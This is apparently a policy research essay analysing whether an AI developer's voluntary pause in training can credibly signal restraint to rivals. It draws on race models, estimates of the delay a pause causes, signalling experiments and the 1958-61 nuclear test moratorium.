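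A laggard's response also depends on how hostile the two sides are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when competitors are only moderately adversarial, a laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and his colleagues, a wider gap instead increases risk in the same model when enmity is high. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind developed less safely, and that neither the level of risk nor their own taste for risk fully explained their choices. A pause by the leader narrows the gap a little, which could make a desperate rival less reckless, but in Armstrong's model a narrower gap makes the leader more reckless. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among real AI developers.

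### When a slowdown gets an answer

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each side makes a single choice about safety, so nobody can respond to a pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at the lower rate *β* with its rival's.

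A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety gains an extra 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time. If it does this alone, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. If both firms do it, each gains only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). What happens depends on how these two gains compare with the risk of disaster:

- If the risk is below the joint gain, the firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety would last.
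- If it is between the joint gain and the solo gain, racing and restraint are both stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above the solo gain, a firm does better by slowing down at least briefly, even against a rival that never will.

A pause is most useful as a signal in the middle range. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows to the pace of safety until its rival draws level. By the paper's formulas, the leader's payoff is 0.370 if the rival then slows down too, 0.340 if the rival races on and the leader has to start racing again, and 0.345 if the leader races from the start. A failed attempt therefore lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%, because the leader can resume racing as soon as the rival ignores the pause. This makes its trust threshold 17%, far below the 67% in the earlier example. The numbers are illustrative, but they show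 why a temporary pause requires much less trust than a permanent stop.

A rival that keeps going during a pause may also be willing to slow down later. When restraint succeeds in this model, the follower races at full speed until it catches up and only then slows down. A leader that paused for six weeks and saw its competitor carry on would learn very little about the competitor's willingness to slow down if the competitor was still ten weeks behind.

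Sometimes a laggard responds to a frontrunner's pause by racing because it is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which racing states accept a 15% risk of catastrophe, calls it Subversion when the frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. The laggard could have responded to the same pause with restraint if it had considered losing control of the technology to be worse. A government that wants a weaker rival to show restraint in return may therefore need to change the rival's view of the danger as well as its view of the government's intentions.

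*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can see each other's progress. In a variant where firms can keep new capabilities private until release, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint breaks down once the delay exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access like that of its employees.

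But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), their other paper of the same year, finds that faster detection can also make it harder for firms to stop. In its model, a firm that stops does so for good, and its rival finds out after a random delay. The rival may be a reciprocator or a type that never stops. A reciprocator can stop first and hope its rival follows, or keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Quick detection makes stopping first more attractive because a reciprocating rival would follow sooner. It also reduces the downside of waiting, which can ruin a plan for both firms to stop on an agreed date.

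In one example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is a reciprocator. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units on average to arrive, two reciprocators can both stop at once. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Speeding up monitoring a little could therefore make restraint less likely, even if speeding it up further would make restraint more likely. This result depends on stopping being permanent. A developer that can restart after six weeks has much less reason to wait for its rival to stop first.

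### Other reasons for a pause

These models assume that a firm stops by choice. In practice, a competitor has to work out why training stopped. A firm willing to reciprocate might be offering restraint, but a leader might just have time to spare. A laggard might have too few chips or a failed training run, and describe the idle weeks as a sacrifice. A company might also be dealing with an accident it doesn't want to disclose, such as a theft of model weights or alarming behaviour in testing.

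These other reasons for pausing weaken the signal even if they are equally common among reciprocators and racers. Suppose there are 100 developers of each type. Forty reciprocators pause to show restraint, and ten racers pause as a bluff. Of the remaining developers of each type, 30% pause for one of the other reasons.

| | Reciprocators | Racers | Share that are reciprocators |
|---|---|---|---|
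| **Pause to signal restraint** | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| **Pause for another reason** | 18 | 27 | 40% |
| **All that pause** | 58 | 37 | 61% |

A rival that could recognise a deliberate signal would be 80% sure it was dealing with a reciprocator. If it sees only that training has stopped, it would be 61% sure, below the 67% threshold from the earlier example, so it would keep racing even though bluffing is no more common. If the developer could rule out enough of the other explanations to halve that 30%, the estimate would rise to 68%, just enough for the rival to hold back.

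In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic's Amodei wrote that the delay did not follow any safety or security incident, or any credible concern that one had occurred. A company hiding an incident would write the same, so the denial is more credible if someone outside the company can check it. One commenter on the post expected that an employee would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Another argued that Anthropic would not waste its credibility on a fake pause for a small gain, and would be tempted to deceive only in the last few months before superintelligence. If that is right, the pause is probably genuine, but it is weak evidence about what the company will do in those months.

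Some of the other explanations should count against the developer more than others. A laggard that could not have trained has given up nothing, so its pause should hardly affect a rival's estimate. A company that stops after an accident, without being forced to by a regulator, has at least put caution ahead of speed once. Its rivals might reasonably expect it to take the next warning seriously too, but they still would not know whether it would hold back without a warning.

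### How much time a pause costs

The length of a pause is a poor guide to the time a developer loses. A simple estimate is:

days lost = length of pause × share of progress stopped × share not made up later

A developer that halts pretraining for 42 days loses about 2.5 days of progress (42 × 0.3 × 0.2) if pretraining accounts for 30% of its progress and it later makes up 80% of what it missed. It can catch up because its researchers keep improving their methods during the halt, so the postponed run starts with better ones. If pretraining accounts for half of its progress and it makes up only half of what it missed, it loses 10.5 days. If it stopped all development and made up none of the missed work, it would lose the full 42 days.

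The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, arrived at a similar figure with a detailed model of AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the company's other research and development continues. Two to three days out of 42 is only 5% to 7%, which in the formula is the share stopped times the share not made up. If pretraining provides 30% of progress, Anthropic would have to make up roughly four fifths of the lost work for the delay to be this short. If it made up none, the delay would be almost 13 days.

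The same group's estimates for other measures depend heavily on what stops and for how long. Lifland also modelled a waiting period before a company uses each new model for AI research. He assumed a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, for every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the group's latest model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies may use to make models more capable.

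| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
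| 60-day wait for every new model (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | The intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

A 14-day wait does more than a six-week pause because it applies to every new model and slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. But Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse, so a 60-day wait gains about four months rather than years. The formula works only for a single pause because it ignores how delays compound from one model to the next.

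All these figures come from one group or from people using its model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the estimates for waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges. The low estimate for Anthropic's pause is still plausible because it requires only that most progress continued and that the company can recover most of the progress it lost.

### Delay and lost position

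Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are so closely matched. He and Lifland can both be right, because Lifland estimates how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive, while Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors. In his essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's earlier sacrifices in similar terms, as giving up revenue or large parts of a commercial lead.

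Lost development time can delay a dangerous capability by one amount and reduce the leader's lead by another. Suppose the leader would reach the capability on day 100 and its rival on day 120. If only the leader loses 30 days, the rival gets there first on day 120, so the capability arrives 20 days later than it would have, and the leader goes from 20 days ahead to ten behind. If both lose 30 days, the capability arrives 30 days later and the leader keeps its 20-day lead. If only the leader loses time, but just 2.5 days, the capability arrives 2.5 days later and the leader is still 17.5 days ahead.

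The signal's credibility depends on the loss of position, since that is what a racer most wants to avoid. The size of that loss depends heavily on which position the racer cares about. A company that depends on having the best model on sale could lose up to six weeks of that advantage if its next release slips by the full delay. A ten-week lead would shrink to four until the company caught up. A racer that cares only about being first to a decisive capability would lose two or three days by Lifland's estimate, and could easily accept that loss in order to bluff. Even the commercial loss identifies a reciprocator only if it would deter a racer, and it would also hurt a reciprocator, which needs customers too.

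Amodei's comparison also assumes that competitors keep moving at their old speed. That is reasonable for other US companies with their own frontier research, but less so for Chinese developers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that during a US pause, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the models and algorithms they could steal would be less advanced. The US would therefore lose less of its lead, which makes a pause easier to accept but also a weaker signal to a Chinese government that understands this effect.

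Lifland would prefer a signal that requires a much greater sacrifice. He argues that the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if those talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. A pause on that scale would be much harder to mistake for a gap between training runs, but the US would lose more of its lead if China did not respond.

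## Experiments on conciliatory gestures and costly signals

Charles Osgood's GRIT, which he set out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), starts much smaller than the long pause that Lifland favours, with steps that the side taking them can afford to see ignored. Osgood was writing about the nuclear arms race. His rules for the side that goes first were roughly these:

- Announce each step in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to respond in some form of its own.
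- Carry out the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing, and make it easy to verify.
- Continue for a considerable time without a response, and vary the kind of step.
- Keep the ability to retaliate, and never take a step that would leave you unable to defend yourself.
- Take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, President Kennedy knew the book and tried something similar with the Soviet Union in 1963.

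An AI developer following these rules might announce a two-week halt to one training run, ask its rivals for any comparable step, and keep its staff and computers ready to restart. That readiness makes the halt safer for a reciprocator, but it also means a racer would lose little by imitating it. GRIT partly makes up for this through repetition, since a racer that wanted to look sincere would have to keep making sacrifices while its rivals gave nothing in return.

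### Testing the rules in the laboratory

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, reviewed the laboratory evidence for Osgood's rules in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978 and found that it broadly supported them. Players cooperated more when an opponent said they would cooperate and then did so, and repeated conciliatory acts built trust. Keeping as much power as the opponent protected the conciliatory player from exploitation.

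Most of the tests put a volunteer in a repeated game against an opponent whose moves the experimenter had scripted. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) used 96 volunteers and three blocks of rounds. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first block and every time in the last. In the middle block, it either kept cooperating half the time or followed GRIT, announcing conciliatory moves, carrying them out and sometimes retaliating. Some volunteers chose before the opponent, some after it and some at the same moment. Those who chose second were closest to the position of a company that sees a competitor pause and then decides what to do.

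A design like this can separate the effect of conciliation from the effect of meeting a cooperative opponent. But an opponent that cooperates half the time is a weak comparison, because it gives people no clear pattern to respond to, and almost any consistent strategy might do better. The scripted opponent also had no fear of losing and no superiors to answer to, so these experiments are better evidence of how people respond to GRIT than of whether anyone would dare to carry it out.

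The evidence on retaliation only partly fits the rule. In another experiment, a scripted opponent answered volunteers' penalties with no penalty, a smaller one, an equal one or a larger one, and then began to make honest promises to cooperate. At first, volunteers who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had faced smaller or larger penalties. This advantage soon faded, probably because the opponent never punished volunteers for exploiting its promises. Not retaliating at all worked about as well as retaliating equally.

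A study of real players offers some support for combining conciliation with firmness. Santa Barbara (1972) compared the early moves of pairs that settled into stable cooperation with those of pairs that settled into conflict, across several games. The cooperative pairs signaled willingness to cooperate but were also firm, a strategy he called cautious trust. Nobody assigned them this strategy, so people already inclined to cooperate may also have been better at being firm. For a developer, firmness could mean saying in advance that it will resume training if a named rival starts a larger run.

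### When one side misreads the other

A developer has to be sure that its rival has defected before it retaliates. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, was the most successful strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It works much less well if players make mistakes.

Suppose two developers repeatedly choose between restraint and racing, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma shown earlier (3 each for mutual restraint and 2 each for mutual racing). Both play tit for tat, and each misreads 5% of the other's moves, whether restraint or racing. If A wrongly concludes that B has resumed training, A races in the next round. B copies that one round later, when A has already returned to restraint, and the two then take turns punishing each other until another misreading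 changes the pattern. In the long run, each holds back only half the time and averages 2.5 per round, and making misreadings rarer only delays this result.

If each developer overlooks one apparent breach in three, they hold back 92% of the time and get an average payoff of 2.92. A developer that raced against such a forgiving rival would average 2.73, so racing is still the worse choice. If the rival overlooked half of all breaches, the racer would average 3.05, compared with 2.95 if it were equally forgiving. Some forgiveness keeps accidents from undermining restraint, but too much gives a rival a reason to race.

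*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod, 1995) recommended either generosity of this kind or contrition, which means accepting punishment for one's own mistake without retaliating. Contrition would help if a team at a paused company started a training run against company policy, but not if a rival wrongly believed this had happened, because the company would have nothing to be contrite about.

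People seem to learn on their own to forgive some defections when moves can go wrong by accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had 384 volunteers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the main versions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing one. However, the volunteers knew the error rate and could learn from many games. AI companies might exchange only a handful of pauses in the time that matters, with no agreed figure for how often their information is wrong.

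Language models can be less forgiving. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, play against an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Current models may well behave differently, but the result is a reason for caution if a company or government asks a model how to respond to an apparent breach.

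### Senders and receivers

The experiments on GRIT tested whole sequences of moves. Kai Quek's experiments isolated the cost of a single signal and measured who would bear that cost and who would believe the signal. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) found that senders behaved much as signalling theory predicts, but receivers did not.

In the main games, the experimenter randomly gave each sender high or low resolve, and the sender could then issue a threat for free or pay to make it costly. The receiver saw the threat and chose whether to back down. Quek set the cost so that, in theory, only resolved senders would pay it. Resolved senders were indeed much more likely to pay, but receivers backed down about as often whether the threat was costly or free. After a free threat, 51% of receivers backed down in the online version and 56% in the laboratory. If all receivers had reasoned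 as the theory assumes, they would have taken a free threat as a sign of weakness and stood firm.

Executives at a developer that pauses for six weeks know what they gave up and may think the message is obvious, while a competitor might see only a delayed product.

Quek later tested all four kinds of cost with 1,707 American adults. They read about Country X, which threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person saw only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. These were the average ratings:

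| | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk costs** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Instalment costs** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible costs** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The ratings should be compared within each row, because the wording must have affected them as well as the cost. In the first column, they run from 3.11 to 4.45 even though the cost is zero in all four cases. For the first three kinds, the average rating was slightly lower at low cost than at no cost, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. A developer that announces a token pause may therefore get no more credit than one that only says it would like to slow down.

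The announced weeks of a pause are instalment costs, which had the weakest effect. At their highest level, they raised the rating by only 0.35 over a free threat, a difference that could be due to chance. Reducible costs raised it by 1.84, but in that version X got back everything it had spent if it carried out the threat, which gave it an obvious reason to follow through. A developer could create a similar incentive by depositing a large sum with a third party that would return it only if the developer completed the pause.

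Some of Quek's earlier experiments, in *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), support the same conclusion. The cost of mobilising troops had no significant effect on whether survey respondents believed a threat, but they found a public threat more credible when backing down would do serious political damage. They also found a threat much less credible when the sender's other behaviour contradicted it. Quek tested this using alternative versions of the events leading up to the Korean War, with and without the US troop withdrawal and Secretary of State Dean Acheson's speech that left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. By analogy, a company that paused pretraining while announcing a record purchase of chips would have trouble persuading anyone that it wants restraint.

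Quek tested only threats, so applying the results to reassurance is an extrapolation. Lang et al. studied signals of cooperation directly, in four experiments with 1,440 Americans. Participants played a public goods game, in which each person chooses how much to contribute to a common fund, and their groups competed for resources. Those who chose to pay for a signal were more cooperative, so the signal brought cooperators together. When the researchers assigned people to signal, the effect disappeared. A pause ordered by a regulator would similarly reveal little about the company's intentions.

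Cheap signals sorted people better than expensive ones in these experiments. This doesn't necessarily contradict Quek's result, because Lang et al. looked at who chose to signal and how well the resulting groups cooperated, while Quek asked observers what they believed. A modest pause could well attract mostly sincere developers and still fail to convince their rivals. A high price can also deter the people it is supposed to identify, as it does in the theory.

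### Building trust with real players

Yoder and Haynes ran the closest laboratory test of a reassuring first step, based on Kydd's two-round model. They recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University, and paired them at random for 24 to 43 games. The computer assigned each player the role of reciprocator or racer and showed both players the chance of meeting a reciprocator, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. In the second round, a reciprocator earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for defecting alone, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. These payoffs imply a trust threshold of 50%. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much.

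The results moved in the direction Kydd's theory predicted. When the first step was worth a fifth of the second, reciprocators sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals. When it was worth twice as much, they sent nearly 85%, but far fewer of them were willing to take the risk. Pairs of reciprocators were most likely to end up cooperating when the first step's value was between these two.

Across all levels of trust, pairs of reciprocators still reached second-round cooperation just over 40% of the time at best. Even when both players knew they had a two-thirds chance of meeting another reciprocator, the best figure was 54%. At the lowest level of trust, 60% to 80% of pairs ended in needless conflict at the middle stakes, where the theory predicts the best results.

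Reciprocators defected in 43% of the cases in which cooperating first was the better choice, so fear of losing a few cents does not fully explain their defections. In one of the high-trust conditions, for example, they could expect 91 cents from cooperating first and 65 cents from defecting. Those who defected in such cases correctly guessed whether their partner was a reciprocator 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated, and a partner's cooperation raised their trust by less. Yoder and Haynes found no sign that players improved with practice.

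The result is discouraging for a first pause because the experiment removed several obstacles that developers face. The players saw each other's moves perfectly and knew both the payoffs and the exact odds of meeting a racer. But they couldn't talk, whereas two companies that want to pause can explain what they are doing and agree on when to do it.

### Who is on the receiving end

Some of the players who gave too little credit to cooperation may have been suspicious people. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, examined this with two survey experiments on the American public, set around the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The experiments compared hawks, who favour force and distrust adversaries, with doves, who prefer conciliation. Costly reassurance mostly persuaded people already inclined to trust the other side. Hawks, who most needed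 reassurance, changed their minds least, so the same gesture widened the gap between their views and those of doves.

Under Bayes's rule, a hawk and a dove who start from different estimates should still treat the same evidence as equally strong. Kertzer and his colleagues found that people instead judge the evidence by their prior views. If so, a pause could reassure the officials in Beijing or Washington who already want an agreement and leave the ones blocking it unmoved. It would then help only if the first group had the power to act. The public at home may matter too. In *Deescalating a Trade War*, Quek and Yeung (2026) stress that a country's own citizens, as well as its rival, respond to how it reciprocates.

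People also seem to need more evidence to infer goodwill than to infer hostility. In *Quick on the Draw* (2022), Kim showed a representative sample of Americans either aggressive or conciliatory moves by another state. Respondents saw it as hostile when the state mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see it as a sign of goodwill when the state withdrew even a large part. A rival developer with the same bias would give more weight to one new data centre than to a training pause of several weeks.

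In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon ran an experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more credible to the politicians, as they did to the public. The politicians' judgments varied a great deal, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained the variation better than their political or military experience did. This is the best evidence here that the findings apply to people in power. The result for sunk costs conflicts with Quek's first experiments, in which they hardly moved receivers. One possible reason is that survey respondents only had to judge how credible a threat was, while Quek's receivers had to act on their judgment.

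Students are a more doubtful stand-in. Yoder and Haynes argue that inexperience should push students away from the theory's predictions, so it is reassuring that the students still moved in the predicted direction. By the same argument, experienced officials might cooperate more often than the students did. An earlier study they cite found that military officers and undergraduates made different choices and gathered different amounts of information.

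Company boards differ from all these samples in ways that have little to do with expertise. A director decides as part of a group, owes legal duties to the company and can ask its researchers how much a competitor gives up by pausing, whereas a survey respondent has a paragraph of text and a few minutes. Better information could help a board recognise a sincere pause, but investors could make it less willing to respond to one. Experiments with students and survey respondents can show that a bias exists and what triggers it, but their results cannot be used to predict how often a board or a cabinet would respond to a pause.

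### Playing out an AI race

Simulation exercises recreate some of these pressures by giving people roles and several hours to bargain. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and leading technology companies as AI becomes more powerful, and facilitators decide the consequences of their choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Races made the simulated world less stable, company and national interests diverged, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. Cybersecurity was often decisive, which matters for a pause because a developer that stops without securing its models may let a rival catch up by stealing them.

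The evidence from these games is facilitators' observations, with no control group, so it cannot show whether a pause made an agreement more likely. The games do show how a plan for restraint can fail when several parties with different aims are involved, a situation the two-player experiments leave out. The games were also run before AI did much of the work of AI research, when a delay of a few weeks mattered less than it does now.

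Compared with *Intelligence Rising*, the 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used a simpler game with choices that were easier to measure. But neither game can show how a government that doubts the danger of advanced AI would respond to a pause, because players in the experiment gained or lost points, and the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* had already decided how dangerous advanced AI would be.

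## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and the 1963 test ban

Governments have tried similar pauses in nuclear testing. A state that stops testing keeps its existing weapons but finds it harder to develop better ones, much as a developer that stops training keeps its current models. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain announced several halts, and declassified papers show how US officials interpreted them. Because these halts involved states, they are a better guide to relations between the US and Chinese governments than to relations between competing companies.

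The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests from 1953 to 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of US documents with commentary (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from these tests alarmed people around the world, particularly after a US explosion in the Pacific in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Both superpowers therefore had a reason to look willing to stop testing, whether or not they were.

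### The Soviet halt and the American offer

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower on 4 April asking the US and Britain to stop too. He gave the danger to people's health as his reason and said the Soviet Union would be free to test again if the others refused, according to *End of Nuclear Tests*, a newspaper report from that month in Papers Past.

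Eisenhower was unimpressed by the Soviet halt. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (8 April 1958), he pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests "of unprecedented intensity", and that the US was about to begin a series it had announced long before. The Soviet Union gave up very little by stopping then, because its scientists had plenty of new results to work on, whereas the US would have had to give up a whole series to match it. The halt was a case of pooling, because a Soviet government with no interest in restraint could have made the same announcement.

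A lasting ban, by contrast, would have preserved an expected US lead. A few days before the Soviet announcement, a panel chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe had told the US government that it could expect to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year. State Department analysts suspected that Moscow saw a ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

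The US test series went ahead. While drafting the reply to Khrushchev, Eisenhower liked one proposal because it might "make Khrushchev squirm", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But his letter also suggested that technical experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban, and Khrushchev agreed. The experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors.

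Eisenhower made his own offer on 22 August, the day after the experts finished. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he proposed to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He was ready to open negotiations by 31 October. After the first year, he would extend the pause a year at a time if an agreed inspection system was working and broader arms control talks were making progress.

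US officials had thought about how the length of the pause would look. *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Goodpaster's record of a White House meeting that month, mentions the option of a nine-month pause. Its disadvantage was that the US would seem to be stopping only until it was ready for its next test series in mid-1959.

The United States gave up more by making this offer than the Soviet Union had by halting its tests. The US weapons laboratories wanted to test small tactical weapons, and Washington also agreed to give Britain weapons design information to secure its participation. But the ten weeks' notice let all three countries fit in more tests before the suspension began. The Soviet Union tested intensively from late September, so its halt had lasted only about six months.

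The US and Britain stopped testing on 31 October, the US with its series unfinished. The Soviet Union continued for a few more days at another site. Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, that this released the US from its offer. He continued the suspension anyway, but warned that he would reconsider if the Soviet Union did not stop soon. The Soviet Union then held no more tests for almost three years. Eisenhower had overlooked one breach and made clear that he would not overlook many, which is roughly the strategy that worked best in the experiments where moves could go wrong by accident. The US lost little by waiting, since it could have resumed testing within weeks.

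### How the pause held without inspectors

Large tests in the atmosphere were hard to hide because they produced sound waves, electromagnetic signals and radioactive debris that instruments could detect from far away. Small underground tests were much harder to identify, since their seismic signals resembled those of earthquakes.

In January 1959 US scientists announced that this problem was worse than the Geneva experts had believed. The Soviet delegation dismissed the new data as a diversion. It was right to doubt the data, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but the Air Force's work was so secret that the error took years to discover. Meanwhile, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Hiding ten kilotons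 would require a cavity of about a million cubic metres. Eisenhower's science adviser told him in July 1959 that the US would have to inspect about 1,715 tremors a year to have a reasonable chance of catching one of a series of small tests. In April 1961 the head of the CIA still thought that detecting such a test would be a matter of luck.

The US papers contain much less about what the Soviet Union could detect. Detecting US tests was probably easier than detecting Soviet ones, because the US usually announced its test series in advance and had a freer press.

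Neither side could rule out cheating, so something other than confidence in each other's compliance must have kept them from testing. A small secret test offered only a small gain, and a series large enough to matter would probably have been detected. Christian Herter, who became US secretary of state in 1959, was willing to accept an imperfect monitoring system for this reason. The US also believed it could wait, and Bethe told Herter in November 1958 that the country already had weapons of every type and size. In addition, whichever government tested first would be blamed.

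That last concern was decisive in December 1959. The original year of Eisenhower's moratorium had run out, and the Pentagon was pressing him to resume testing. Vice President Richard Nixon observed that this would be difficult with a summit and a presidential visit to the Soviet Union coming up. On 29 December, Eisenhower announced a compromise in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). The moratorium would end on 31 December and the US would be free to test, but it would give notice first and continue its laboratory research in the meantime.

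The US replaced its promise not to test with a promise to announce a test first. In Fearon's terms, Eisenhower had untied his own hands, because the US could now resume testing after an announcement without breaking its word. It still gave up whatever it might have learned from testing. The pause lasted another 20 months on this basis.

France complicated the moratorium because it was an American ally but did not take part. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960, so one Western country was testing while the Soviet Union was not. The issue came up again in 1963, when negotiators drafted the test ban's withdrawal clause. The US wanted to be able to withdraw if China tested, and the same wording would let the Soviet Union withdraw if France tested. The Chinese government might similarly give US companies little credit for pausing AI development if a developer in a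 country allied with the US kept training.

In the spring of 1960, the negotiators came close to an agreement that would have banned all but small underground tests and placed a moratorium on those. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the summit that might have settled the remaining points collapsed.

### The Soviet resumption of September 1961

On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It did so the next day, and US acoustic sensors identified the explosion almost immediately. On 3 September President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric test ban that would need no inspectors. The Soviet Union kept testing, and on 5 September, after its third explosion, Kennedy ordered US tests to restart underground.

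In the address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of having prepared its tests in secret for many months. He did not describe the intelligence behind this, but the speed and size of the series support him. The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The US resumed testing underground on 15 September 1961 with a yield of only 2.6 kilotons, although Kennedy had wanted a bigger test than the first Soviet one, which was 100 kilotons or more. He announced on 2 November that preparations for atmospheric tests were under way, but the tests did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost six months later.

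The moratorium covered only explosions, so preparing for tests did not break it. The US was also preparing, though less urgently than the Soviet Union. In late July 1961 Kennedy had approved measures to get ready for tests in 1962 or later, and in early August he told his National Security Council that the US should clearly resume testing fairly soon. By then each side had reason to expect the other to restart, and the Soviet Union had more to gain from going first. A week after the Soviet Union resumed testing, a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, said his government was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced US weapons programme. He counted 70 Soviet tests and over 100 American ones, though the true American figure was closer to 200, and the pause had kept the Soviet Union behind.

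Kennedy concluded that the US should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He argued that the side preparing in secret gains a head start, and that the other side can't protect itself by staying ready, because good scientists will not keep concentrating on an experiment that may never happen and large laboratories cannot stand by indefinitely. He also expected Soviet leaders to interpret further restraint as "a failure of will" rather than goodwill.

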